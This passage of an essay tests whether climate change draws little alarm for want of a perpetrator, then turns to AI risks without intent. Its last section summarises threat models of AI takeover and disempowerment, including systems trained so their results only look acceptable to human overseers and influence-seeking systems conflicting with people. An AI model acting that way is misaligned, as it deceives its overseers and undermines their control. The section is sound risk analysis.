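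The finding agrees with the laboratory experiments in which people rated the same number of dead birds as worse when a human accident killed them than when a natural event did. It extends the effect to real storms and to a belief people already hold. It is also the most direct evidence that what people think causes climate change is related to how bad they think its effects are.

But the participants already held these beliefs before the study. People who accept that humans are warming the planet probably differ from those who do not in other ways, such as their politics, their trust in scientists and how much news about climate disasters they follow. Any of these differences could make a hurricane seem worse. *Lay detection of unusual patterns in the frequency of hurricanes* found that people decide whether to attribute hurricanes to climate change based partly on what they already believe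 about the climate. When participants rate how much a storm hurt people, their answers may therefore reflect their position on climate change.

*The perceiver's social role and a risk's causal structure* reports a more mixed result from an experiment that varied the cause itself. In it, 270 people read about environmental risks, some with human causes and others with natural ones, and judged them from the point of view of a mayor, an expecting parent or an environmental activist. When humans were the cause, participants assigned more blame, felt more outrage and were more inclined to act aggressively towards those responsible. Their assessment of the consequences changed less, and overall they gave more weight to what might happen than to who was at fault.

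This suggests that a human cause mostly makes people angrier and does less to make the danger seem larger. Gilbert counts anger as part of the response, so he could cite the result as support. It gives less support to the hope that pointing out the human cause will make people think the threat is larger.

Both studies compare human causes with natural ones, not deliberate harm with unintended harm. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 59 per cent of Americans said global warming is mostly human-caused and 27 per cent said it is mostly natural. Leniency towards natural causes might help to explain why the 27 per cent are less concerned, but it is a poor explanation of why the majority still put other problems first.

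### Distance, cost, party and lobbying

Several other explanations do not involve the missing perpetrator. The closest to Gilbert's theory is psychological distance, the sense that something is remote in time or place, will happen to other people, or may not happen. Americans expect global warming to harm others more than themselves. In the April 2026 survey, 68 per cent expected it to do at least a moderate amount of harm to future generations, 64 per cent to the world's poor, and 45 per cent to themselves.

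Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues argued in 2023 that this distance is overstated. The same survey partly supports them, since 47 per cent of Americans thought warming was harming people in the United States "right now" and 46 per cent said they had personally experienced its effects. Climate change may have seemed more like a problem for the future when Gilbert wrote in 2006.

People still seem to worry more about climate change when its damage is close to them. AlphaGalileo's *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide* reports that people who had experienced a climate-related hazard in the past five years were more likely than others in their country to call climate change a very serious threat. Experiencing a heatwave made about as much difference as having a university education. People who already worry about the climate may be quicker to remember a hot week as a heatwave,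 which would exaggerate the effect. But if even part of the effect is real, concern can rise when the damage comes closer, even if no one's intentions have changed.

Cost and free riding can stop even people who are thoroughly alarmed from acting. Free riding means benefiting from other people's efforts without contributing. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost of the cut but gets only a small part of the benefit, because the whole world shares the climate. Each country is therefore tempted to let the others make the cuts, even if all of them would prefer joint action to none.

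The 125-country survey found signs of this. People guessed that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would give 1 per cent of their income, when 69 per cent said they would. For each additional percentage point of compatriots a person expected to contribute, their own likelihood of contributing was about half a point higher. This is a correlation, and generous people may assume that others are generous. Willingness was also lower in the richest fifth of countries (62 per cent) than in the poorest fifth (78 per cent). Rich countries emit more and would have more habits to change, so the pattern fits an explanation based on how much people would have to give up, but poor countries are also more exposed to the damage, which could also explain it.

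However, cost may not be the main obstacle to American public support for climate policy. Yale and George Mason found that 58 per cent of registered voters expected clean energy policies to lower electricity prices or leave them unchanged. Any of them who still do not vote for such policies must have another reason.

Many Americans' level of concern about climate change may depend on their politics. In the 2025 survey of global threats, 84 per cent of American liberals called climate change a major threat, compared with 20 per cent of conservatives. In Germany, 25 per cent of people who like the right-wing party Alternative for Germany called it a major threat, compared with 78 per cent of those who dislike the party. Both sides face the same unintended warming, so the lack of intent cannot by itself explain gaps of more than 50 percentage points. It could contribute indirectly if people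 on the left are more likely to see oil companies as culprits.

Terrorism divides Americans in the opposite direction from climate change. Republicans were more than three times as likely to call international terrorism a very big problem as they were to call climate change one, while Democrats were more than twice as likely to say this of climate change as of terrorism. If evolution had made people much more alarmed by threats that come from an enemy, one would expect to see this in both parties. Perhaps the tendency exists and party loyalty outweighs it among Democrats, but then it is not the main influence on how a society ranks its dangers.

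National averages hide this division. Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* reports a 2026 poll in which Republicans' worry fell to a new low of 6 per cent. A theory of why people are not alarmed must therefore explain why Democrats are fairly alarmed and Republicans hardly at all. Party cannot explain everything either, because even among Democrats, more people called inflation a very big problem than said the same of climate change.

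Industry lobbying could weaken policy by persuading politicians directly, whatever the public thinks, or by spreading doubt and so reducing public concern. In Eos' *UN Emissions Gap Report*, Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, blames the shortfall on inaction by rich countries and on "climate deception and obstruction by fossil fuel interests". Her accusation does not measure how much lobbying achieved.

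American policy differs enough from public opinion to leave room for such an effect. In April 2026, 77 per cent of registered voters, including 56 per cent of conservative Republicans, supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. Meanwhile, the Trump administration was weakening limits on emissions from power plants, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026). The administration also withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement, and US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, the largest increase of any country, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. Lobbying could explain the gap between opinion and policy, but so could voters who support a policy without caring much whether they get it.

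### Why terrorism drew more action

Sunstein combined several of these explanations when he compared American reactions to terrorism and climate change. He pointed out in 2007 that the Iraq war had already cost the United States more than the expected cost of complying with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that it never ratified. He thought the difference reflected not only the villainy of terrorists but also what Americans expected from each policy. They expected action against terrorism to make them safer soon at a tolerable cost, and action on climate change to cost a good deal and do little for them in the near future.

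Sunstein thought opinion on climate could change without a villain, because outrage is only one influence on this rough calculation. For instance, he thought a striking disaster could change opinion by convincing Americans that they had something to gain soon. But his comparison, like Gilbert's, involves two threats that differ in many ways, so it does not rule out that outrage is the main influence.

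Pew's surveys on national problems provide a small check on this explanation. The share of Americans who called international terrorism a very big problem rose from 26 per cent in April 2021 to 38 per cent in April 2026. Terrorists meant to do harm in both years, so something besides intent must have caused the rise. Recent events and media coverage are obvious possible causes, and both would fit Sunstein's point about easily recalled examples.

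Terrorism is also a dread risk, which here means a rare event that kills many people at once. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* (Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic, 2013) compares an event that kills 100 people at once with one that kills 10 people a year for 10 years. Both kill the same number of people, but people fear the sudden event more and go to greater lengths to avoid it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and fatal road crashes increased.

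Bodemer and colleagues list several possible reasons why people fear dread risks more than continuous ones. Dread risks seem uncontrollable and catastrophic. People may not know how many deaths continuous risks cause, since these make less news. Sudden disasters are also easier to recall. And for most of human evolution people lived in groups that seldom exceeded 100, so one disaster could wipe out everyone a person depended on. They support this last idea with a finding that fear rises with the number of people a risk kills up to around 100, but not beyond.

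The researchers argue that the stronger fear of dread risks, which many people regard as a mistake, may be sensible. In their simplest example, a population of 40 has ten people in each of four age groups, and every young adult has one child per time step. If five young adults die at once, the population falls to 35 and then to 30, where it stays. If one dies in each of five steps, the population declines from 39 to 30 over six steps. Five people die in both cases, but the population loses 20 more person-years (the area between the two population curves) when they die at once, because the missing parents have no children in the meantime. In more detailed simulations, including one with the population of the United States, sudden deaths also usually led to a greater loss of person-years. The difference was greatest when the victims were children or young adults.

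These simulations show what sudden losses do to a population. They are not evidence of what goes on in a frightened person's mind, and the researchers say they can only speculate about where the fear comes from. The account still matters here because it does not depend on intent. The researchers' examples of dread risks include earthquakes and pandemics as well as terrorist attacks.

Gilbert's comparison of terrorism and influenza does not show whether people react to intent or to the clustering of deaths, because the two threats differ in both. The attacks of 2001 killed almost 3,000 people in one morning. Seasonal influenza kills far more, but its deaths are spread across the world and recur every year, and most of its victims are old. The two explanations lead to different predictions about Gilbert's imagined lightning strike on two airliners. He thought hardly anyone would remember the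 date, whereas a theory based on clustered deaths predicts a good deal of fear.

Most of the harm from climate change is continuous. Heat and crop failure kill people in many places over many years, and statisticians often have to estimate the number of deaths afterwards. A flood or a hurricane can kill many people at once, but people then dread the disaster itself and may not connect it with climate change.

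### Two strong responses without a perpetrator

Ozone depletion and COVID-19 suggest that people can respond strongly to a threat without an enemy. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. Nobody who made or used CFCs intended to cause skin cancer. Even so, many American consumers gave up aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned most uses of CFCs in them. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited production of the gases. Every country in the United Nations has since ratified it, and production of the main CFCs has almost ended.

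Ozone depletion closely resembles climate change in terms of intent. In both cases, useful products release invisible gases, the damage is a side effect, and companies kept selling the products after scientists had warned them. Something else must therefore explain the difference in outcome, most likely cost. A few firms made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes, and American officials estimated that controls would benefit the United States far more than they cost, even before counting benefits abroad. That removed much of the temptation to free ride. Partisanship also mattered less. A Republican administration negotiated the treaty, and the Senate approved it without a dissenting vote.

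It is less clear that ozone depletion caused much alarm. Skin cancer was a personal threat, and a "hole" in the sky is easy to picture. But diplomats, scientists and a handful of companies were responsible for most of the response, and they may have needed much less public pressure than a fossil fuel phase-out would. The case is strong evidence that good policy does not require a perpetrator, but weaker evidence that a threat can cause alarm without one.

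COVID-19 clearly caused alarm. In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools, borders and workplaces and told billions of people to stay at home. The world economy shrank by about 3 per cent that year. In nine advanced economies that Pew surveyed, 74 per cent of people called infectious disease a major threat to their country in 2020. Some people blamed the Chinese government for concealing the outbreak, and some suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. But even an escape would have been an accident, and governments that accepted neither claim imposed much the same restrictions as governments that accepted at least one.

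COVID-19 and influenza are a better-matched pair than Gilbert's anthrax and influenza. Both diseases come from respiratory viruses that spread from person to person, and neither involves intent. Yet COVID-19 brought much of the world to a halt, while influenza returns every winter and draws little response. COVID-19 killed several times as many people in its first year as influenza does in a typical one, and it was new, sudden and frightening in hospital wards that had no treatment for it. These differences were enough to produce a very large gap in response without any difference in intent.

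Alarm about disease also faded without any change in intent. In the same nine countries, the share of people who called it a major threat fell from 74 per cent in 2020 to 61 per cent in 2022 and 50 per cent in 2025. Much of the decline was reasonable because vaccines and immunity had reduced the danger, but people may also have got used to the virus.

The pandemic is also a problem for the explanation based on cost, since few peacetime policies have cost more than the lockdowns. But a country that restricted contact protected its own people within weeks, whatever its neighbours did. People may be put off less by the cost of a policy than by having to pay it mainly for the benefit of others or of a later generation.

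### Five threats compared

The table compares the cases on Gilbert's four features (intent, moral offence, nearness and suddenness) and on the cost of acting. Most entries are rough judgments, and a reader could fairly dispute several.

| Threat | Does anyone intend the harm? | Moral offence | Near in time | Sudden | Cost of acting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism after 2001 | Yes | Strong | Yes | Yes | High | Strong alarm and policy |
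| Seasonal influenza | No | Slight | Yes | No | Low | Little alarm, routine vaccination |
| Ozone depletion | No | Slight | Partly | Partly | Low | Some alarm, strong policy |
| COVID-19 | No | Some, mostly at rule-breakers | Yes | Yes | Very high | Strong alarm and policy |
| Climate change | No | Divided | Partly | Mostly not | High, with benefits shared worldwide | High concern, weak policy |

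These cases show that a society can be greatly alarmed by a threat that nobody intends, as it was by COVID-19 in 2020, and can act effectively against one, as it did over ozone. But Gilbert never said that intent was indispensable, and COVID-19 had at least two of the other features he listed. The cases are consistent with a weaker form of his theory, in which intent adds to alarm but other features can make up for its absence.

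Five cases are too few to show how much intent adds, especially because terrorism, the only one with a perpetrator in the strict sense, also has every other feature that is supposed to cause alarm. Suddenness looks like the best predictor of alarm in the table, but with so few cases, at least one feature was likely to fit well by chance. The cases were also chosen with the argument in mind. Gilbert picked terrorism and influenza because they suited it, and ozone and COVID-19 are included here because they count against it. Anyone who fills in the table already knows the outcome of each case, which makes it tempting to call a threat "sudden" because people reacted to it.

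The most useful test would be a threat that somebody intends but that, like climate change, is slow, distant and expensive to prevent. If it caused much more alarm than climate change, intent would be the natural explanation. A hostile country that spent decades secretly warming the planet would be ideal, and Gilbert in effect imagined one when he said that Americans would go to war over an Iranian plot to do the same damage. He may well be right, but even a war would not show that people were reacting to the intent alone, because a country that attacks the climate on purpose can also be made to stop and might do something worse next.

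## What happens when climate change is given a perpetrator

If climate change causes too little alarm because it lacks a perpetrator, people should become more alarmed when a campaigner tells them that somebody is to blame for it. This is the most direct test of Gilbert's claim because it changes only the blame. The warming is still as slow, distant and expensive to prevent as before, whereas terrorism differs from climate change in more than having a perpetrator.

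An ideal experiment would randomly assign people to two groups, give both the same facts about warming, and tell only one that particular companies knew what their products would do. It would then measure how alarmed each group was, which policies it supported and what its members did over the following months. None of the experiments below does all of this. Most vary something close to blame, such as how threatening a message is or whether it mentions other people's anger. Even the ideal experiment would test only the looser form of the theory, in which a culprit is enough even if it meant no harm, because researchers could not honestly tell people that oil companies wanted the planet to warm.

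### How fossil fuel companies came to look like perpetrators

The accusation that the companies knew about the danger and encouraged the public to doubt it is older than Gilbert's essay. Jacquet (2017), in *Guilt and Shame in U.S. Climate Change Communication*, traces it to 1991, when the New York Times exposed an industry attempt to "reposition global warming as theory". In 1995 the journalist Ross Gelbspan described in Harper's Magazine how oil and coal companies relied on a small group of sceptics to make the science look unsettled. By 2016 even the Rockefeller Family Fund, started by heirs to the Rockefeller fortune, was calling ExxonMobil's efforts to confuse the public "morally reprehensible conduct".

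Internal documents strengthened the case. Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, analysed 180 texts by Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, which the two companies formed when they merged in 1999. The texts were 32 internal documents, 72 scientific papers and 76 New York Times advertorials, which are paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles. The researchers used statistical methods to find words that were unusually common in one set compared with another. The table gives some of their counts.

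| Term | Internal documents | Advertorials |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 or carbon dioxide | 1,053 | 138 |
| Fossil fuel | 144 | 9 |
| Greenhouse effect | 119 | 10 |
| Demand | 21 | 40 |
| Risk or risks | 7 | 49 |
| Consumers | 0 | 21 |

ExxonMobil's staff wrote privately about carbon dioxide and its effects, while the company's public statements said more about "risk", which makes warming sound like something that might not happen, and about consumer "demand". Supran and Oreskes argue that the language of demand shifted responsibility for emissions from the company to its customers, by presenting ExxonMobil as merely meeting the public's need for energy. They compare this with the tobacco industry, which knowingly sold a deadly product, denied the harm and shifted responsibility on to smokers. They expect fossil fuel companies to use the same argument against regulation and in court, where ExxonMobil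 faces lawsuits alleging deceptive marketing.

Word counts are evidence of what a company emphasised, but not of what its readers came to believe. The point about demand is partly true, since consumers do choose to drive and fly. Still, the documents make ExxonMobil look much like Knobe's chairman, who knowingly harms the environment for profit. Unlike the chairman, who says he doesn't care about the harm, ExxonMobil advertised its tree planting and its support for energy research at Stanford.

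Gilbert treated the lack of a villain as a fact about global warming. If Supran and Oreskes are right, it is partly a result of advertising, and exposing the companies ought to undo some of that effect. Yet the case against the companies became better documented between 2016 and 2026, while the share of Americans who told Pew that climate change was a very big problem barely changed. This is only a rough test, because many Americans may never have heard the accusation and other events could have hidden its effect.

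### Blaming everyone and blaming a few

Moving the blame on to consumers matters because people respond differently when they are the culprits. Jacquet explains the difference by distinguishing guilt from shame. Guilt comes from a person's own conscience, so it works only on individuals. Shame needs an audience, and critics can use it against a company or a government as well as a person. In October 2008 the oil company Chevron appealed to energy users' guilt with advertisements at public transport stops in Washington, which showed friendly faces and captions such as "I will unplug things more". Six months later activists shamed the company by adding "while Chevron pollutes" to the slogans.

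Guilt about the climate has some effect. Jacquet cites studies in Germany and the United States in which people who felt guilty were more willing to help repair the damage or cut their own emissions. But a guilty person can often feel better after doing something trivial. In a survey of more than 500 Americans, people thought turning off the lights was the most effective way they could save energy, although driving causes far more emissions. People can also use one good deed to excuse a lapse elsewhere. In one experiment, households given weekly feedback on their water use cut it by about 6 per cent but used about 6 per cent more electricity. Campaigns seldom try to make people feel guilty about failing to vote or lobby, although voting and lobbying would do more to change policy.

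In theory, shame works best against rare behaviour. Nearly everyone burns fossil fuels, so few people lose face by doing so, but only a few organisations have spread doubt about climate science. Jacquet's evidence that shame changes behaviour comes partly from an American election in which people were substantially more likely to vote after receiving letters that threatened to tell their neighbours whether they had voted. This evidence may not apply to oil companies, which don't have to live next door to the people judging them.

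Shaming also has a different aim from raising the alarm. It can succeed if it embarrasses the company's directors, even if the public hardly notices. Gilbert's theory predicts that members of the public who see a culprit will find the danger itself more urgent.

### More anger

Psychologists have reason to expect a culprit to change what people feel. People tend to become anxious and withdraw when they cannot tell where a threat comes from or what to do about it, but are more likely to become angry and confront it when they can identify its source and think that something can stop it. People cause climate change and it has known remedies, so Spaiser, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of communicating climate change threat*, predicted that hearing about the threat would make people angry.

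Researchers tested this on 570 British residents in July 2021, using two videos of five to six minutes each. The control video, used in half the conditions, calmly explained atmospheric processes with diagrams from a scientific institute. According to The Society Pages' summary *Who's to Blame for Climate Change?* (2025), the other video was by an environmental activist group and was about Welsh villages that rising seas could make uninhabitable. Participants then rated their anger about climate change from 0 to 100 and said whether they were willing to take steps such as campaigning for new policies, buying an electric car or eating less meat.

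People who watched the video about the villages were angrier and more willing to act, and angrier people tended to be more willing. But the experiment varied how threatening the information was, not whether anyone was to blame for the threat. One video also showed people losing their homes in the participants' own country, so its effect may be due to nearness and sympathy.

If the viewers did see a culprit, they may have supplied one themselves. Spaiser and colleagues cite research in which people who were angry about climate change often directed their anger at politicians and governments. These people see whoever failed to prevent the harm as the perpetrator. That makes it easier to find someone to blame for an agentless threat, since some official could have done more about almost any large danger.

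The video had a different effect on people with what the researchers call an authoritarian predisposition, meaning they value conformity and tradition over independence. These participants were less angry about climate change and less willing to act. After the threatening video they expressed more authoritarian attitudes, such as support for harsher penalties for criminals. Spaiser and colleagues think such people are reluctant to be angry with their own leaders and so turn their anger on people who do not conform. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not observe anyone's anger moving from one target to another. Fear without anger could also make people want more order.

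The sample was not meant to be nationally representative. Participants were 33 years old on average, and more than two-thirds were women. The researchers also measured anger straight after the video, so their result is evidence that a message can arouse anger, but not that the anger lasts until the next election.

### More support for policy

Anger does not necessarily make people support policies such as a carbon tax. In *Moral Values and Ideology*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, the political scientist James Reeves (2024) tested whether an accusation changes support for policy in an experiment with 805 Americans in August 2022. He gave each participant a statement, supposedly by a US citizen, about a vote in the Senate. In two of the four versions, both parties had voted to tighten limits on carbon emissions, and in the other two they had voted to remove the limits. For each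 outcome, one version was neutral and the other began "Real Americans have been betrayed!" and accused the parties of conspiring on behalf of elites, with the help of the media. Reeves then asked participants whether they agreed with the Senate's decision.

The accusation lowered support for tighter limits, as expected, because the villains in this version were the people trying to cut emissions. The version about removing the limits is a better test, because its villains were helping polluters, so blaming them should have turned people against the decision. Instead, liberals objected to it less than they did in the neutral version. Conservatives with strongly populist views, who see politics as a struggle between good people and a corrupt elite, supported removing the limits more.

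These differences were small, about one point on a seven-point scale, and some of them may reflect confusion, since people might have sided with the Senate because they disliked the ranting tone. Participants' political views, attitudes to climate change and other measured characteristics accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in support for tighter limits after the neutral statement, but only 25 per cent after the populist one. The populist statement also named no company or politician, which Reeves thinks weakened it. The experiment is good evidence that angry language about elites does not automatically increase support for climate policy, but weak evidence about how a documented case against an oil company would affect that support.

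Dislike of large companies can even reduce support for rules that restrict them. Economists have several reasons to think big firms cope with regulation better than small ones. For instance, big firms can spread the cost of lawyers and new equipment over more sales, and they have more influence over how officials write the rules. In *Climate regulation's effects on businesses and public support for climate action*, Menon, Nissen and Osgood (2025) told some participants in a nationally representative American experiment that large firms would adapt to climate rules easily while small ones would struggle. They told others that the rules would be hardest on high-emission firms, and gave a control group neutral information.

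People who read about large and small firms supported climate regulation less than either of the other groups. The effect was linked to dislike of big corporations, although some of the results were also consistent with worries about jobs. Menon and colleagues think that people judge a policy partly by whether it hurts companies that seem to deserve it, such as heavy polluters rather than small shops. By this reasoning, blaming big business helps climate policy only if people expect the policy to hurt big business.

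Moral language without a named villain has also had mixed results. *Green and Good?* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 715 Americans, compared a control message with messages based on care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority or purity. People did not support climate policies more when a message matched their values. The result counts against the idea that the right moral framing is enough to win support, but little more than 100 people saw each message, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

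Telling people that others are angry has had more encouraging results. *Anger consensus messaging can enhance expectations for collective action and support for climate mitigation* reports a pilot study and two experiments with 1,529 people in total. Messages that described growing public anger at American inaction could raise both support for cutting emissions and the expectation that other people would act together. The messages may have worked mainly by raising that expectation, rather than by giving people an enemy. The 125-country survey found that people are more willing to contribute when they expect others to, and a message about hope or determination might have raised the same expectation.

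### More action

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment here, which tested 17 messages and exercises on 31,324 Americans. A megastudy tests many methods at once on the same outcomes, so researchers can compare them fairly. According to Stanford's *How to motivate collective action on climate*, participants could sign a petition, write to a representative, donate to a climate organisation or commit to attending a demonstration, among other things. Some of these are promises, but they are closer to action than answers to survey questions about policy.

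Several of the 17 methods relate to blame. One was to tell people that about 57 per cent of Americans were angry about their country's inaction. Another was to emphasise Americans' shared responsibility for past emissions, an appeal to collective guilt. A third used emotional stories of environmental damage and successful protest, and drew attention to how the stories made people feel. The most consistently effective method was instead a message about successful campaigns, combined with the claim that taking part makes people happier and brings them closer to others. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. This does not mean that anger failed, but people apparently needed a reason to think that acting would work more than they needed an enemy.

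An appeal to purity was also among the most effective, and it had positive effects even among Republicans. It described America's natural monuments as sacred and warming as a stain on them. Gilbert would count this as moral offence, one of his four features. But the culprit in the message was "we", so it offended people's values without giving them a villain. The results may differ from those of *Green and Good?* because Goldwert and colleagues had more participants, well over a thousand for each method on average. They also asked people to write about keeping nature pure, which takes more involvement than reading a message.

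Other experiments suggest that attitudes are easier to change than behaviour. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. Since even the most-cited messages had modest effects, a speech about ExxonMobil that changed opinion by a few points would be relatively effective.

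### The costs of naming a villain

A campaign that names a culprit can make people angry at the wrong target. If Spaiser and colleagues are right about displaced anger, some people who hear about climate change will become harsher towards criminals and outsiders, who have nothing to do with it. A company is also harder to confront than a person. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, an article reposted by Vote Earth Now, describes research in which people judged disruptive protesters much the same whether they targeted fossil fuel companies or the general public. The researchers suggested that participants saw both company employees and shoppers as fairly ordinary people. Someone may blame an oil company and still sympathise with staff who cannot get into the building.

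Anger can also divide the public. Spaiser and colleagues cite American research by Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart in which feeling angry was associated with more support for climate policies among liberals and less among conservatives. Blaming a villain could therefore widen the gap between the parties if it appeals mainly to people already worried about the climate. But this danger is easy to exaggerate. *Green and Good?* tested for increased outrage at people with different environmental views and found none, and the messages in the registered report worked about equally well on both parties. Neither study tested an explicit attack on the oil industry, which many conservatives might take as an attack on their own side.

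The desire to punish a culprit can get in the way of preventing the harm. People in the experiment by Menon and colleagues were put off by the fact that large firms could comply easily, but easy compliance is normally an advantage because it makes a rule cheaper and more likely to last. A lawsuit over deceptive advertising could punish a company and compensate its victims without reducing how much oil people burn. Prevention may also depend on the culprit's cooperation. The firms that made CFCs were as plausible villains as the oil companies, but the world also needed their substitutes for CFCs.

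## AI risks in which nothing is trying to do harm

Climate campaigners can point to oil companies that knew what their products did. But some researchers think AI could do lasting damage to society even if no company, government or machine is trying to cause it. One way this could happen is through optimization pressure, the repeated selection of whatever scores best on a measure.

### How selection produces harm

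Suppose a firm tests 1,000 versions of an app and keeps the one people use most. Each version has a real benefit, V, such as helping people find what they want, and a harmful effect, E, such as making the app hard to put down. Both raise usage, so the measured score is V + E. Say V and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1.

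The score then also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the winning version scores about 1.41 × 3.24, or 4.6. Since the benefit V and the harmful effect E vary equally, each contributes half of that on average, or about 2.3. Only about 11 of the 1,000 versions have a harmful effect that large. Nobody at the firm wanted E, and this can happen without anyone knowing that E exists.

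Testing more versions produces more harm. The best of ten has an average E of 1.1, and the best of a million has an average E of 3.4. Average V grows just as fast, so the firm sees no reason to stop. If a unit of E hurts users as much as a unit of V helps them, the winner is on average no better for them than a version picked at random, and if it hurts them twice as much, the winner is worse.

The firm could avoid this by measuring E and choosing on V alone. The winner would then have a benefit of about 3.2 and, on average, no harmful effect. But its usage score would also be only about 3.2, while a rival that kept selecting for usage would score 4.6. If usage brings in revenue, the firm would lose business to that rival.

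The half-and-half split depends on V and E varying equally. If E varied half as much as V, it would supply only a fifth of the winning score. Selection also removes the many defects that drive users away. The example shows how harm can arise without intent, but not how much harm real products do.

The harm is an accident at first. Once someone at the firm works out what E does and the firm keeps the winner anyway, the harm becomes a foreseen side effect, and the firm resembles Knobe's chairman. There can then be a perpetrator even though the product hasn't changed.

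In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest that something similar has already happened online. Companies use A/B testing, showing different versions to different users and keeping the one that performs better. The researchers say, without giving measurements, that A/B testing and recommendation algorithms have made content increasingly addictive. They expect AI to find people's weaknesses more efficiently, which in the example would mean a million versions instead of a thousand.

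### Getting what can be measured

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) applied this kind of reasoning to a whole society. In the first part of his account, machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". He thought an AI catastrophe would probably not involve a powerful, malicious system that surprises its creators.

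*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* sets out the reasoning. Goals that are easy to measure are easier to pursue than others. For example, a benefits office can count the claims it closes more easily than it can tell whether people received what they were due. Human institutions already have this problem, but machine learning makes the difference in difficulty much larger. As AI takes over more work, society keeps pursuing measurable goals well after they stop matching what people want. This outcome is worse than the one in the app example, where the benefit keeps rising with the score. The essay expresses doubt that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, but treats none of the three objections as decisive.

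In comments below his post, Christiano explains why such a failure might cause little alarm. He imagines developers training systems to take actions whose results look acceptable to people on video. Such systems would probably avoid killing anyone, and Christiano expects the videos to look fine even after things have gone wrong. To see the problem, people would have to understand facts that are too complicated for them.

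He also conceded that this phase could look brief to an onlooker, because very advanced AI might soon follow. So a threat without a perpetrator need not be slow. The second part of Christiano's story does involve agents, because training produces systems that seek influence and eventually come into conflict with people. The researcher Carl Shulman complained in the comments that Christiano's wording led readers to overlook the robot armies this implied.

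### Processes that do not depend on who takes part

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, took the idea of harm without a culprit further. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction, but no single human or machine is the cause. He defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that continues in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts, such as a war or an economy.

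The process in his best-known stories is competitive pressure to produce. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later summarised it in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote:

1. Companies automate their internal work in order to operate faster.
2. They prefer to deal with other fully automated companies, because those deals also go faster.
3. These companies come to form a "production web" that needs neither human workers nor human customers.
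4. Companies in the web then have no commercial reason to protect people, and eventually harm them.

The weak point in this story is that companies have shareholders, and AI that did what the shareholders wanted would presumably not poison them. For the story to work, either the AI must not quite do what its owners want, or each owner must gain from their own company and suffer from all the others. The second possibility resembles free riding on climate policy.

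In 2024 Critch estimated an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity would go extinct by gradually ceding control to AI. This is one researcher's judgment, not a calculation. His account of the process is useful even if the estimate is far too high, because it shows a limit to blaming individual companies. If competitors replace any company that holds back, shaming one company out of the market does not reduce the danger.

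### Harms that accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes what she calls an accumulative risk, in which a series of smaller, different harms combine to gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes have made people distrust what they see, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might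 have recovered from the blackout, but here each problem makes the others harder to fix.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since the same connections also helped people develop and distribute vaccines.

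Her scenario includes perpetrators, such as hackers, bioterrorists and whoever launches the cyberattack, but none of them intends the whole collapse. If Gilbert is right, people would react strongly to the attack and much less to the years of decline that made it so destructive.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe that could happen without an attack. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think these systems' dependence on human work and thought matters more, although it is less visible. If AI takes over that work, the systems could continue to function after losing much of their incentive to serve people.

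People have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. American consumer spending is about 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. A firm that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one that insists on human oversight, so firms hand over more and more decisions. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and production shifts towards what AI systems and their operators need. In the milder version, people remain comfortable, perhaps through state payments, but lose influence over what the economy produces. In the harsher version, they can no longer compete for land and energy and struggle to afford necessities.

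Culture has depended on people to spread its ideas and customs, and a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. This put a rough limit on how harmful a belief could be. Once AI systems write, recommend and discuss much of what people read, an idea could spread because those systems tend to pass it on, even if it harms people. AI could also try out new variations of ideas faster than people learn to resist the harmful ones.

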